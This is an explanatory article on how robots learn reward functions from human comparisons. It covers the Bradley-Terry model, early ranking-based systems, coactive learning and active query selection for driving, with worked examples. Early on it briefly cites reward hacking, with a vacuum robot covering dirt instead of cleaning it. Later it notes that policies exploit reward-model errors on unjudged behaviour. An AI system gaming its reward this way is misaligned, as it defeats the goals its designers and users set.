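# Learning from human preferences in robotics: how robots learn rewards from comparisons

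## How a robot can learn a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for training robots from human judgements. A person watches two short pieces of robot behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a numerical score, which the robot learns to make as large as possible. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for most tasks in a home or workshop nobody knows how to write one down.

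Setting a table is one such task. According to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the score would have to cover where the cutlery lies, how gently the robot treats fragile plates, how fast it works, and whether people nearby feel comfortable, so the robot must not point a knife at them.

At every moment the robot is in some *state*, meaning the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and it takes an *action*, such as a small movement of the arm. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, often one or two seconds, that a person can watch as a clip. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to pick its next action from what it observes. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number, and reinforcement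 learning adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total.

### Why formulas and demonstrations fall short

A designer could give the robot one point for a fully set table and nothing otherwise, but a robot that starts with clumsy, half-random movements will almost never earn the point, so it can't learn from it. The rule also treats a chipped plate and an intact one alike. Designers therefore add partial credit for steps such as reaching a fork or lifting a cup, but every extra term gives the robot another way to earn points without setting the table. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey also notes that a designer with several aims has to weigh them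 against each other. For example, the designer must decide how many seconds of delay a chipped plate is worth, and few people could give a figure.

A person can instead teach a robot by *demonstration*, carrying out the task as an example, for instance by steering the robot remotely. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) notes that arms with many joints are often too hard to operate by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adds that a good demonstration may be impossible when the robot's body is very different from a human's. People can still recognise when such a robot does a task well, even if they can't steer it through the task themselves.

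People may also demonstrate something other than what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated course, then brought them back on a later day as passengers. The simulated car drove itself in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and the passenger's own, though passengers weren't told that one was theirs. Overall, they preferred a more defensive style than their own, so a car that copied their driving faithfully would give them a ride they liked less. On each task, 80 to 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The size of the gap between how they drove and what they preferred is uncertain, because the group was small and young, the simulator gave no sense of motion, and the difference was statistically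 significant on only two of the four driving tasks. Its direction fits a survey of 352 people at Florida Atlantic University, which led its researchers to recommend cars that behave like a less aggressive version of human drivers, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*.

### The ancestor: inferring a reward from behaviour

The first methods for learning a reward used demonstrations. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour maximises, assuming the behaviour is optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and learns behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any demonstration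 because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the possible rewards, they proposed heuristics that favour the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a robot can imitate an expert without resolving the ambiguity about the expert's reward. They assumed that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed and distance to other cars. Two policies with the same average feature totals then earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. By closely matching the expert's totals, their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

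This result is useful for copying a good driver but helps little when the driver is bad. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform the demonstrator. The ambiguity also returns when the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward can fit demonstrations perfectly in one environment and be essentially arbitrary in another wherever actions have different effects there. The same action can have different effects in a simulator and on a real robot.

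Pedro Lima and colleagues in Lisbon worked on the same inverse problem but used an evaluator's comparisons of different behaviours as the data, so nobody had to perform the desired behaviour.

### A statistical model of choice

Turning choices into numbers requires a theory of how people choose. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), using examples such as judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. Thurstone supposed that an observer's reaction to each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so the same observer may not always choose the same one. The proportion of times the observer chooses each specimen shows how far apart the two lie on that observer's own scale. Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that such judgements have no objective test of correctness, which is also true when a person judges how a robot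 lays a table.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the formula that robotics adopted to Ernst Zermelo in the late 1920s. Bradley and Terry, whose names it carries, rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived a general version from axioms, in which a person picks each option from a set with probability proportional to that option's strength. The Bradley–Terry model is the case of two options. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that Thurstone's approach also yields Luce's rule if the observer's reactions follow a double-exponential distribution instead of a Gaussian. Earlier work cited there suggests that the choice between these two distributions matters little in applications.

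For robots, the options are two segments, A and B. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards over all the steps of A, and let the strength of a segment be the exponential of its total. Then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

The right-hand form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between the two totals. If A totals 2 and B totals 1, the strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the chance of choosing A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. The formula assumes that people judge a segment by its total reward, which later work on regret disputes.

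Training runs the formula backwards. Each question put to a person is a *query*, and the stored answer is a *label*, y, equal to 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. A *reward model* is an estimate of the reward function, and the training program adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the queries:

loss = −Σ [ y ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) ln P(B over A) ].

The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted the person's answers. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, the query adds 0.31 to the loss when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. For a tie, *PrefMoE* (2026) follows the common convention of setting y = 0.5, which trains the model to give the two videos closer total rewards. The same model and loss were still the usual choice in 2026, although *Robometer* (2026) instead trains one network that takes both videos as input and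 predicts which one is preferred.

### Fitting two weights by hand

An invented example with two features shows the procedure. Score each table-setting segment by the number of items the robot placed correctly and the number of times it knocked the china:

R = w₁ × items + w₂ × knocks.

A person answers four queries.

| Query | Segment A | Segment B | Choice | Chosen minus rejected (items, knocks) |
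|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 item, 0 knocks | 0 items, 0 knocks | A | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 item, 0 knocks | 1 item, 1 knock | A | (0, −1) |
| 3 | 1 item, 1 knock | 0 items, 0 knocks | B | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | 2 items, 1 knock | 0 items, 0 knocks | A | (2, 1) |

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every prediction is 50% and the loss is 4 × 0.69 = 2.77. Each round multiplies the last column of each row by the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, then adds the results to the weights. (This is gradient descent with a step size of 1.) In the first round each multiplier is 0.5, and the weights become w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. The loss falls to 1.96, but the model still gives the person's answer to query 3 only a 38% chance, because the weight for a knock is half the size of the weight for a placed item.

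In the second round the multipliers are 0.27, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.18, so query 3 has the most influence on the update. The new weights are w₁ = 1.01 and w₂ = −1.32. The model now gives the person's four answers probabilities of 73, 79, 58 and 67%, and the loss is 1.50. The person never said how bad a knock is, but their answers to queries 3 and 4 together imply that it outweighs one placed item but not two.

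Further rounds keep lowering the loss, and the weights never settle. Doubling both weights lowers the loss to 0.84, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.05, but neither changes the order of the segments. If the person had answered each query several times and occasionally reversed their answer, the weights would have settled at a finite size determined by how often the answers flipped.

### What comparisons cannot fix

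The formula uses only differences between totals, so adding 10 to every segment's total changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues set this offset by shifting their model's rewards to an average of zero. Comparisons can show that one segment is better than another without showing that either is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour that results. It warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure.

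Adding the same amount to the reward at every step is harmless as long as all attempts last equally long. If the robot can end an attempt early, adding a point per step encourages it to continue longer, and subtracting one to finish sooner. The robot cannot learn which of these rewards is correct from comparisons between segments of equal length.

The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. A fuller version of the model multiplies the difference R(A) − R(B) by a number β, called the rationality coefficient or inverse temperature, which represents how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large β they always pick the segment with the higher total. Only the product of β and the reward affects the predictions. If the totals for A and B are 2 and 1 and β = 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing A, and the chance is the same if the totals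 are 20 and 10 and β = 0.1. The robot therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with mild ones.

Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Bıyık and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the reward used by its *synthetic teacher*, a program that answers queries in place of a person, until the average preference probability is 0.9. Fixing the scale does not itself change which policy is best, because it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

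Skalse and colleagues concluded from the same mathematics that a robot can learn more from a person who errs in a known way than from one who never errs. Perfect answers reveal only the order of the segments. If errors grow more frequent as two segments get closer in value, the robot can infer the size of the gap from the error rate. It needs to know that size whenever outcomes are uncertain. For example, a robot that could carry two plates at once, at some risk of dropping one, has to know how much worse a broken plate is than a second trip. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors that follow the formula exactly. Real data sets are small, and real people make other kinds of mistake, so in practice the size of a gap is much less certain than which segment is better.

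Each answer also carries little information. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten answers, and usually many more. Suppose the robot knows that the total rewards of two segments differ by 1, but has no idea which segment the person values more. The person's answer will be right 73% of the time, so it conveys only about 0.16 of a bit about which segment is better. Much of the later research focuses on choosing queries whose answers are more informative.

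### Ratings, corrections and demonstrations

Other kinds of feedback carry more information per answer but are harder to give. A rating assigns a number, or simply "good" or "bad", to a single piece of behaviour. The person has to apply the same scale to every clip, whereas in a comparison they judge one clip against another. Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons are less biased and more consistent than ratings. Wirth and colleagues accept that graded scores hold more information in principle, but doubt that people can provide the extra information reliably.

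A person can correct a robot by taking over the controls or by pushing its arm onto a better path. The correction can count as a comparison in which the person prefers the improved trajectory to the original. A demonstration can also count as a comparison if we assume that the person prefers it to every trajectory they did not show. Demonstrations provide a lot of information at once, including style and timing, but they also reflect the clumsiness of the controls and the demonstrator's habits.

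A robot can learn a reward from both demonstrations and comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues use a few demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward, then refine that estimate with comparisons. They proved that, under their model of the person, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse.

Comparisons have a weakness too, which Torne and colleagues stress. If one attempt is faster and the other safer, there may be no clear answer about which is better. Two short segments may also come from different stages of the task and be hard to compare at all.

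### Act, ask, fit, retrain

The usual method is a loop of four steps. The robot acts under its current policy and stores the trajectories. The program picks pairs of segments from these trajectories, and a person labels the better segment in each pair. The program then fits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. Finally, reinforcement learning retrains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the robot uses the improved policy to collect new trajectories for comparison.

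Christiano and colleagues run these steps in parallel, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the person, but the person has to stay involved throughout training. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and as a policy improves, it soon produces behaviour that they haven't. For example, if the early comparisons only show a robot reaching for plates, the model's scores for stacking will be guesses when the robot starts to stack them. If those scores are too high, reinforcement learning will train the robot to exploit the error. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

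## The first robots taught by ranking their attempts, 2011 to 2014

In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* introduced an early version of this loop, a training method that relied only on a person's rankings of the robot's attempts. The method came from swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots work together. A designer can say what the swarm should achieve but often doesn't know what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate its part. Simulators help little, because the computation they need grows faster than the size of the swarm, and because real robots differ from one another due to manufacturing tolerances.

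### Ranking whole attempts

The policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, which turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. In each cycle the robot ran one policy for a fixed time, and the expert ranked the resulting trajectory against all the earlier ones. (Later versions only asked whether it beat the best so far.)

The program then described each trajectory in numbers, using only the robot's own log. Whenever the logged sensor and motor values differed enough from every combination stored so far, the program stored them as a new state. Each number was the share of time the robot had spent in one of these states. For example, if 500 of a trajectory's 2,000 steps were close to a state typical of having a wall on the left, the number for that state was 0.25.

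The reward model gave each state a weight, and a trajectory's score was the weighted sum of its entries, w·u. To find the weights, the program solved this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, subject to w·u(better) − w·u(worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every ranked pair.

This method, a ranking support vector machine, tries to make each trajectory outscore every lower-ranked one by at least 1. It penalizes any shortfall ξ and favors smaller weights. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, which treats an answer as a chance event, it treats an answer as a constraint to satisfy as far as possible. The margin of 1 also sets the scale of the reward, which comparisons alone do not determine.

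To find the next attempt, the program made seven random variations of the best policy, had the robot run each one, and kept the one with the highest score. In the maze experiment, it repeated this ten times before showing the expert the winner, so the robot made about 70 unwatched runs for each one the expert judged. States the robot had never visited had a weight of zero, so the score alone would have kept the search close to familiar behaviour. The program therefore added a bonus for trajectories that visited different states from all the earlier ones.

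Although the method was meant to work without simulators, Akrour and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with a synthetic teacher. In the maze, the robot's sensors had a range of 6 cm, so it could not tell most open places apart. It reached the goal after an average of 39 ranked attempts. A search that used the teacher's preferences directly, without a reward model to filter out poor candidates, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the method needed about a tenth as many ranked attempts as the direct search.

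These savings depended on fitting the reward model to a description of the robot's behaviour. When the researchers fitted it to the 121 network weights instead, they saved nothing, because a tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards.

### Choosing which attempt to show

The bonus favoured unfamiliar behaviour whether or not the expert was likely to approve of it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced it with a form of *active querying*, which means choosing queries for how much their answers are expected to teach the reward model. Their rule considers every set of weights that agrees with the answers so far. Under each one, the expert would keep the better of the new trajectory u and the best trajectory so far, b. The rule picks the u for which the kept trajectory has the highest average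 score:

value of showing u = average over w of max(w·u, w·b).

Suppose three sets of weights remain, all equally likely, and b scores 5 under each. Trajectory X scores 6, 6 and 4, an average of 5.33. Trajectory Y scores 9, 3 and 3, an average of 5. Showing X is worth (6 + 6 + 5)/3 = 5.67, and showing Y is worth (9 + 5 + 5)/3 = 6.33. The rule selects Y because b is still available if the expert dislikes Y. This calculation is too slow with hundreds of states, so APRIL approximates it by solving the support vector problem twice, once for each possible answer.

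Akrour and colleagues tested the rule on two standard simulated problems, neither involving a robot. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill, and in the other, a doctor chose drug doses over 12 months to shrink a tumour without too much toxicity. APRIL needed about 15 rankings on each problem to match inverse reinforcement learning, which took seven rounds on the car and two on the cancer problem but started from an expert's demonstration. The synthetic teacher never made mistakes, which mattered once a person replaced it.

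### Mistakes on a real robot

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a person taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to a second, stationary robot whose lights were on, as a first step towards docking. The researchers reduced the e-puck's camera picture of 52 by 39 pixels by hand to 16 states: five distances combined with three directions, plus one state for "nothing in sight". After each attempt, the person put the robot back at the start and triggered its front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for "neither".

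In all five runs, five answers from the expert were enough for the robot to learn a policy that reached the goal. But in one run the expert mistakenly preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. The state "nothing in sight" then received the highest weight, and the next policy sent the robot the wrong way. The robot recovered one round later. The experts were the researchers, who knew the task and the method well.

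Recovery was possible because the program now had a model of mistakes. In this model, the person always answers correctly if the scores of two trajectories differ by more than a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly from 50% for equal scores to 100% at δ. Since δ is unknown, the program averages over all values between 0 and a maximum M. With M = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a 67% chance of a correct answer, and a difference of 0.5 gives 92%. The program uses a separate δ for each answer, so that one large mistake doesn't make it treat the other answers as unreliable.

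Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, combined this model with APRIL's way of choosing attempts and tried the combination on several tasks. The Nao in the table, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand.

| Task | Answers needed | What the program had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 states | 30 | 1,000 random moves |
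| Nao, 13 states | 10 | 1,000 random moves |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 | 1,000 random moves |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 33,000 recorded moves |
| Riding a bicycle | 15 | a full simulator |

The counts of answers are low partly because the program already had at least a rough model of what each action would do (last column), so the person only had to supply the goal. On the pole task, the researchers also described each trajectory by nine features, one of which measured how much time the pole spent close to balance. Two answers were enough to give that feature the highest weight.

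A further experiment varied the synthetic teacher's reliability and the reliability the program assumed. The teacher made more mistakes when the program assumed it was less reliable, whatever its true reliability. A program that gives the teacher's answers less weight learns more slowly and keeps showing poor attempts, which are harder to tell apart. It would therefore be a mistake to assume, as a precaution, that a person is very unreliable. However, a formula generated the mistakes in this experiment, and later work on label noise examines other ways in which people err.

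### Comparing actions, or short stretches

Two other groups started from different kinds of comparison. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, compared single actions. They wanted to avoid arbitrary numerical rewards. Earlier researchers working on the cancer problem had given a patient's death a reward of −60, and no calculation could justify that figure over −50 or −600. Fürnkranz and colleagues also wanted to allow for pairs of treatments where neither was clearly better.

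Their algorithm picks a set of sample states. In each one, a simulator tries every available action and then follows the current policy to the end. If the trajectory that began with action a is better than the one that began with a′, the program records that a beats a′ in that state. It trains one classifier for each pair of actions, and in any new state the classifiers vote on the best action. The next policy takes the winning action in each state, and the process repeats. This method can learn from any pair of actions, while an older version could learn from a state only if one action was clearly the best.

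This method requires too many comparisons to suit a human judge well. A robot with five actions has ten pairs of actions to compare in each state, so 100 sample states produce up to 1,000 comparisons in every round. Fürnkranz and colleagues took their comparisons from simulated trajectories. The simulator must also be able to start from any chosen state, which is rarely practical with a physical robot.

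Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had a synthetic teacher compare short stretches of behaviour. Their program learns a probability distribution over policies instead of a reward model. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the program draws two policies from this distribution, runs both from the same starting state, and asks the teacher which result is better. It then raises the probability of every policy whose behaviour from that state would be closer to the preferred stretch than to the other. The program can choose pairs of policies that behave very differently, or pairs whose comparison should change the distribution most.

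This approach needs a measure of how far apart two trajectories are. Wilson and colleagues used straight-line distance between states, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to use when a state contains many numbers. The approach also needs someone who knows which starting states are worth asking about.

Akrour and colleagues report that their 2014 method needed 2 answers for the pole, compared with about 15 for Wilson's method, and 15 for the bicycle, compared with about 20. But their teacher judged whole trajectories, which lasted 3,000 steps for the pole and up to 30,000 for the bicycle. The number of answers is therefore a poor guide to which method would take more of a person's time.

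### Improving the robot's own proposal

In all these methods, the program had to find better behaviour by itself, and the person could only approve or reject it. Jain and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, let the person help with the search. Their robot proposes a path for its arm, and the person responds with a slightly better one, which needn't be good. This approach, called coactive learning, came from earlier work by Shivaswamy and Joachims on systems such as search engines.

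The score of a path is again a weighted sum of features, φ. After each response the program changes the weights by

w ← w + φ(improved path) − φ(proposed path).

Unlike the update in the table-setting example, this one always adds the full difference, however well the model had predicted the person's choice.

Suppose the robot is carrying a knife, and the features are closeness to a person and length of the path. The proposed path has values of 0.8 and 1.0, and the improved path has 0.5 and 1.2. Starting from zero, the weights become −0.3 for closeness and +0.2 for length. The person meant to penalize closeness, but the weight on length is an accident, since they accepted a longer path only to keep the knife away. Later corrections that shorten a path will cancel that weight, but until then the robot slightly prefers longer paths.

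Jain and colleagues also gave a bound on regret, which is how much worse the proposed path is than the best possible one by the person's own standard. If each response closes at least a fixed fraction of that gap on average, the bound on average regret over T tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many tasks halve it. Smaller improvements loosen the bound, but it still shrinks at the same rate. The bound assumes that the person's standard is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If people care about something that no feature measures, some regret can remain however long they teach.

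The experiments used Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms, on supermarket checkout tasks, where the right path depends on the item and on what is nearby. A person could pick a better path from several on a screen, or push the arm to move one point of the proposed path. A planning program worked out how to move the joints, so the robot had to learn only which paths people liked. Akrour and colleagues say that separating planning from learning in this way avoids a common failure, in which a program gets stuck near a mediocre solution because it never tries anything different enough. But the person needs more skill than someone who only ranks attempts.

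In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel and colleagues (2014) taught a robot to grasp objects using numerical ratings instead of rankings. Their program requested ratings for only some of the robot's attempts and predicted the rest.

### When a person decides to step in

Jain's rule uses how a person changes a path, but not when they decide to change it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses both. The data were 876 corrections from 120 people who watched a seven-jointed Kinova arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it at any time.

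The researchers turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. For the first, they matched the corrected path to the robot's planned path at 30 points and assumed that the person preferred the corrected one at every point. For the second, they took the robot's movement before the interruption and assumed that each moment was slightly worse than the one before. They also tried assuming that the robot does well at first and then gets worse. This sounds more realistic, but it gave poorer results in both of their tests.

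The first test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. Comparing the paths point by point worked far better than comparing them as wholes. The second was to predict how long it would be until the person stepped in. The comparisons from before the interruption did best, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons. Combining both sets of comparisons worked well on both tests, and also with people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combination was not significantly better than the best single set on either test, so its advantage is that one system can make both predictions.

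Wang and Fitzgerald ran these tests on recorded data and did not use the learned values to control the arm. It is still unknown whether a robot trained this way would need fewer corrections. Training for the first test also used the true goals, so the comparisons alone do not explain its success.

### What held the early systems back

Most of these systems could learn only what their designers had thought to measure. The e-puck was limited to its 16 states, Wilson's method to its distance formula, and Baxter to its list of path features. The 2011 method built its own states from the robot's log, but the number of states grows exponentially as the distinctions get finer. Listing the share of time spent in each state also leaves out order, so raising a hand and then lowering it looks the same as lowering it and then raising it.

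Most of the robots were simple too. The e-puck chose from five actions and the Nao from three. Baxter was more complex, but its planner needed an accurate model of the arm and its surroundings. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that methods that search directly among policies, like the 2011 method, typically suit policies with fewer than a hundred parameters.

Watching whole trajectories was slow, and a single answer did not show which part of an attempt the person had disliked. Akrour and colleagues raised this problem in all four of their papers. In their 2014 paper, they imagined a robot that could ask whether the trouble was its dancing or its running. Christiano and colleagues later showed people short clips instead and replaced the hand-made features with a neural network.

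## Learning driving styles by choosing which questions to ask

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, also used hand-made features, but tried to learn more from each answer about how people want a car to drive. Demonstrations are an unreliable guide to this because, as Basu and colleagues found, people may want a car to drive more defensively than they do themselves.

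Comparisons avoid that problem, but only if the clips show the right situations. Choosing between two clips of an empty road doesn't show how much room a person wants the car to leave for others. Ordinary driving data rarely include the hardest cases, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. The program therefore creates each question from scratch, including the traffic.

### A belief about five weights

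The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in most of the early systems. The dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes five features. They measure how close the car is to the edges of the road, how well it keeps to a lane, how far its speed is from the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it is to another car. The last feature is a bell-shaped curve that reaches further along the other car's direction of travel than to its sides, so being five metres behind that car counts as closer than being five metres beside it. A clip's total reward is R = w · Φ, where Φ holds the five features summed over the clip and w holds their weights.

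The program keeps a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. At first, every w with a length of at most 1 is equally likely. After each answer, the program updates the belief with the Bradley–Terry formula:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·φ)).

Here φ is the features of clip A minus those of clip B, and I is +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. Sets of weights that predicted the answer keep most of their probability, and the others lose most of theirs. No set's probability drops to zero, so one mistaken answer can't rule out the correct weights. The program can't store a probability for every possible w, so it represents the belief by a random sample of weights, with more of them where the probability is higher.

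### Removing as much of the belief as possible

A question consists of a starting position for both cars, a series of actions for the other car, and two alternative series of actions for the car whose driving the person is judging. To score a question, the program calculates how much of the belief each answer would remove. The update multiplies every probability by a number below 1, so the total shrinks until the program rescales it to 1. The amount lost before rescaling is the *volume removed*. A question's score is the volume removed by whichever answer removes less:

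score = min( average of [1 − P(A | w)], average of [1 − P(B | w)] ).

Suppose the belief contains four sets of weights, each with a probability of 25%. For one question, the person has a 90% chance of choosing A under two of the sets and a 10% chance under the other two. If the person chooses A, the probability left is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, so half is removed. Choosing B also removes half, so the question scores 0.5. For another question, the chance of choosing A is 90% under three of the sets and 10% under the fourth. Choosing A removes 0.3 and choosing B removes 0.7, and the score is the smaller amount, 0.3. The program picks the first question because its answer is harder to predict.

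The program can also calculate how small changes to the cars' starting positions and actions affect the score. It uses this to improve a question step by step until no small change helps, although a very different question might still be better.

The program chooses one question at a time, so it may do worse than a strategy that plans ahead, but Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse. To remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best strategy would remove, it needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95%, that factor is 3, so 30 questions remove at least 95% as much on average as the best possible 10. The proof assumes that people's errors follow the formula, and it does not account for errors from sampling or from searches that stop at a mediocre question. Sadigh says that without these assumptions there is no strict guarantee.

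### Ten questions for each driver

In simulation, a synthetic teacher with a hidden set of weights answered the questions. Sadigh compared the method with two simpler ones. The first picked a traffic situation at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief and showed the best trajectory under each. The second scored questions by the volume they would remove, but could only choose from a fixed sample. The full method came closer to the hidden weights than either, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. After 200 questions, its belief was centred close to the hidden weights.

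A further test indicates why composing questions helped. Sadigh let the programs pick any difference in the five features directly, without finding trajectories that produce it. Scoring questions by volume still helped, but composing them no longer beat the fixed sample. A fixed sample can cover the possible differences in five features, but not all the combinations of starting positions, traffic and steering.

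Sadigh then tested the method with people, who each answered ten questions. The program started from a reference belief about the weights, since ten answers would not have been enough to learn them from scratch. Participants rated driving based on their learned weights, on slightly altered weights and on heavily altered ones. They preferred the learned weights, but most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can adapt to individual drivers. Sadigh attributes this to the limits of the features and the simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed.

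### Why two identical clips get the top score

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found a flaw in volume removal, which gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. Identical clips have equal total rewards under any weights, so every set of weights predicts a 50/50 answer. Whichever clip the person picks, the update halves the probability of every set of weights. This removes half the volume, which is the most any question can guarantee. But because every probability shrinks by the same factor, the belief is unchanged after rescaling.

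The flaw also weakens the bound. Ten pairs of identical clips would remove 99.9% of the volume, but the program would learn nothing from them. In their later paper on combining demonstrations with comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives little indication of how well the robot learns.

Volume removal still worked in practice because the search usually stopped at another question before reaching a pair of identical clips. Sadigh's program also used a simpler curve, min(1, exp(I w·φ)), instead of the logistic one to speed up its updates. This curve leaves the belief unchanged when the clips are identical, so if the program used it to score questions too, identical clips would have scored zero.

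Nearly identical clips are a more practical problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that has to learn its owner's preferred merging speed, which is somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. One way to halve the range is to ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but no passenger could feel the difference.

Suppose that all speeds in the range are equally likely to be the owner's favourite, and that each mph away from it lowers the reward by one unit. The totals for 24.9 and 25.1 mph then differ by at most 0.2, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the owner picks the better one at most 55% of the time, and the answer conveys about 0.007 of a bit. A choice between 22 and 28 mph divides the range at the same point, but most owners would clearly prefer one, and the answer conveys about 0.76 of a bit. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

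### Questions that are hard to predict but easy to answer

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest *information gain*, which is the amount that its answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if their weights were known. A good question is therefore one whose answer is hard to predict but easy for the person to give.

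The table applies both rules to the four sets of weights from the earlier example.

| Question | Chance of A under each set of weights | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, even split | 90, 90, 10, 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Clear difference, uneven split | 90, 90, 90, 10% | 0.3 | 0.41 bits |
| Identical clips | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks a comparison between identical clips joint first, above a question that would teach the program something. Information gain ranks that comparison last and takes about as much computing.

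With synthetic teachers, the robot learned faster using information gain on all four simulated tasks, which included driving and tossing an object into a basket. The teachers also made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. In the user studies, 15 people judged the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 judged a reaching task on a real Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, although this difference was not statistically significant on the Fetch. On the two simulated tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. The researchers did not test this preference on the Fetch. Participants had ranked the features by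 importance beforehand to help them answer consistently, so they may have been more consistent than ordinary users.

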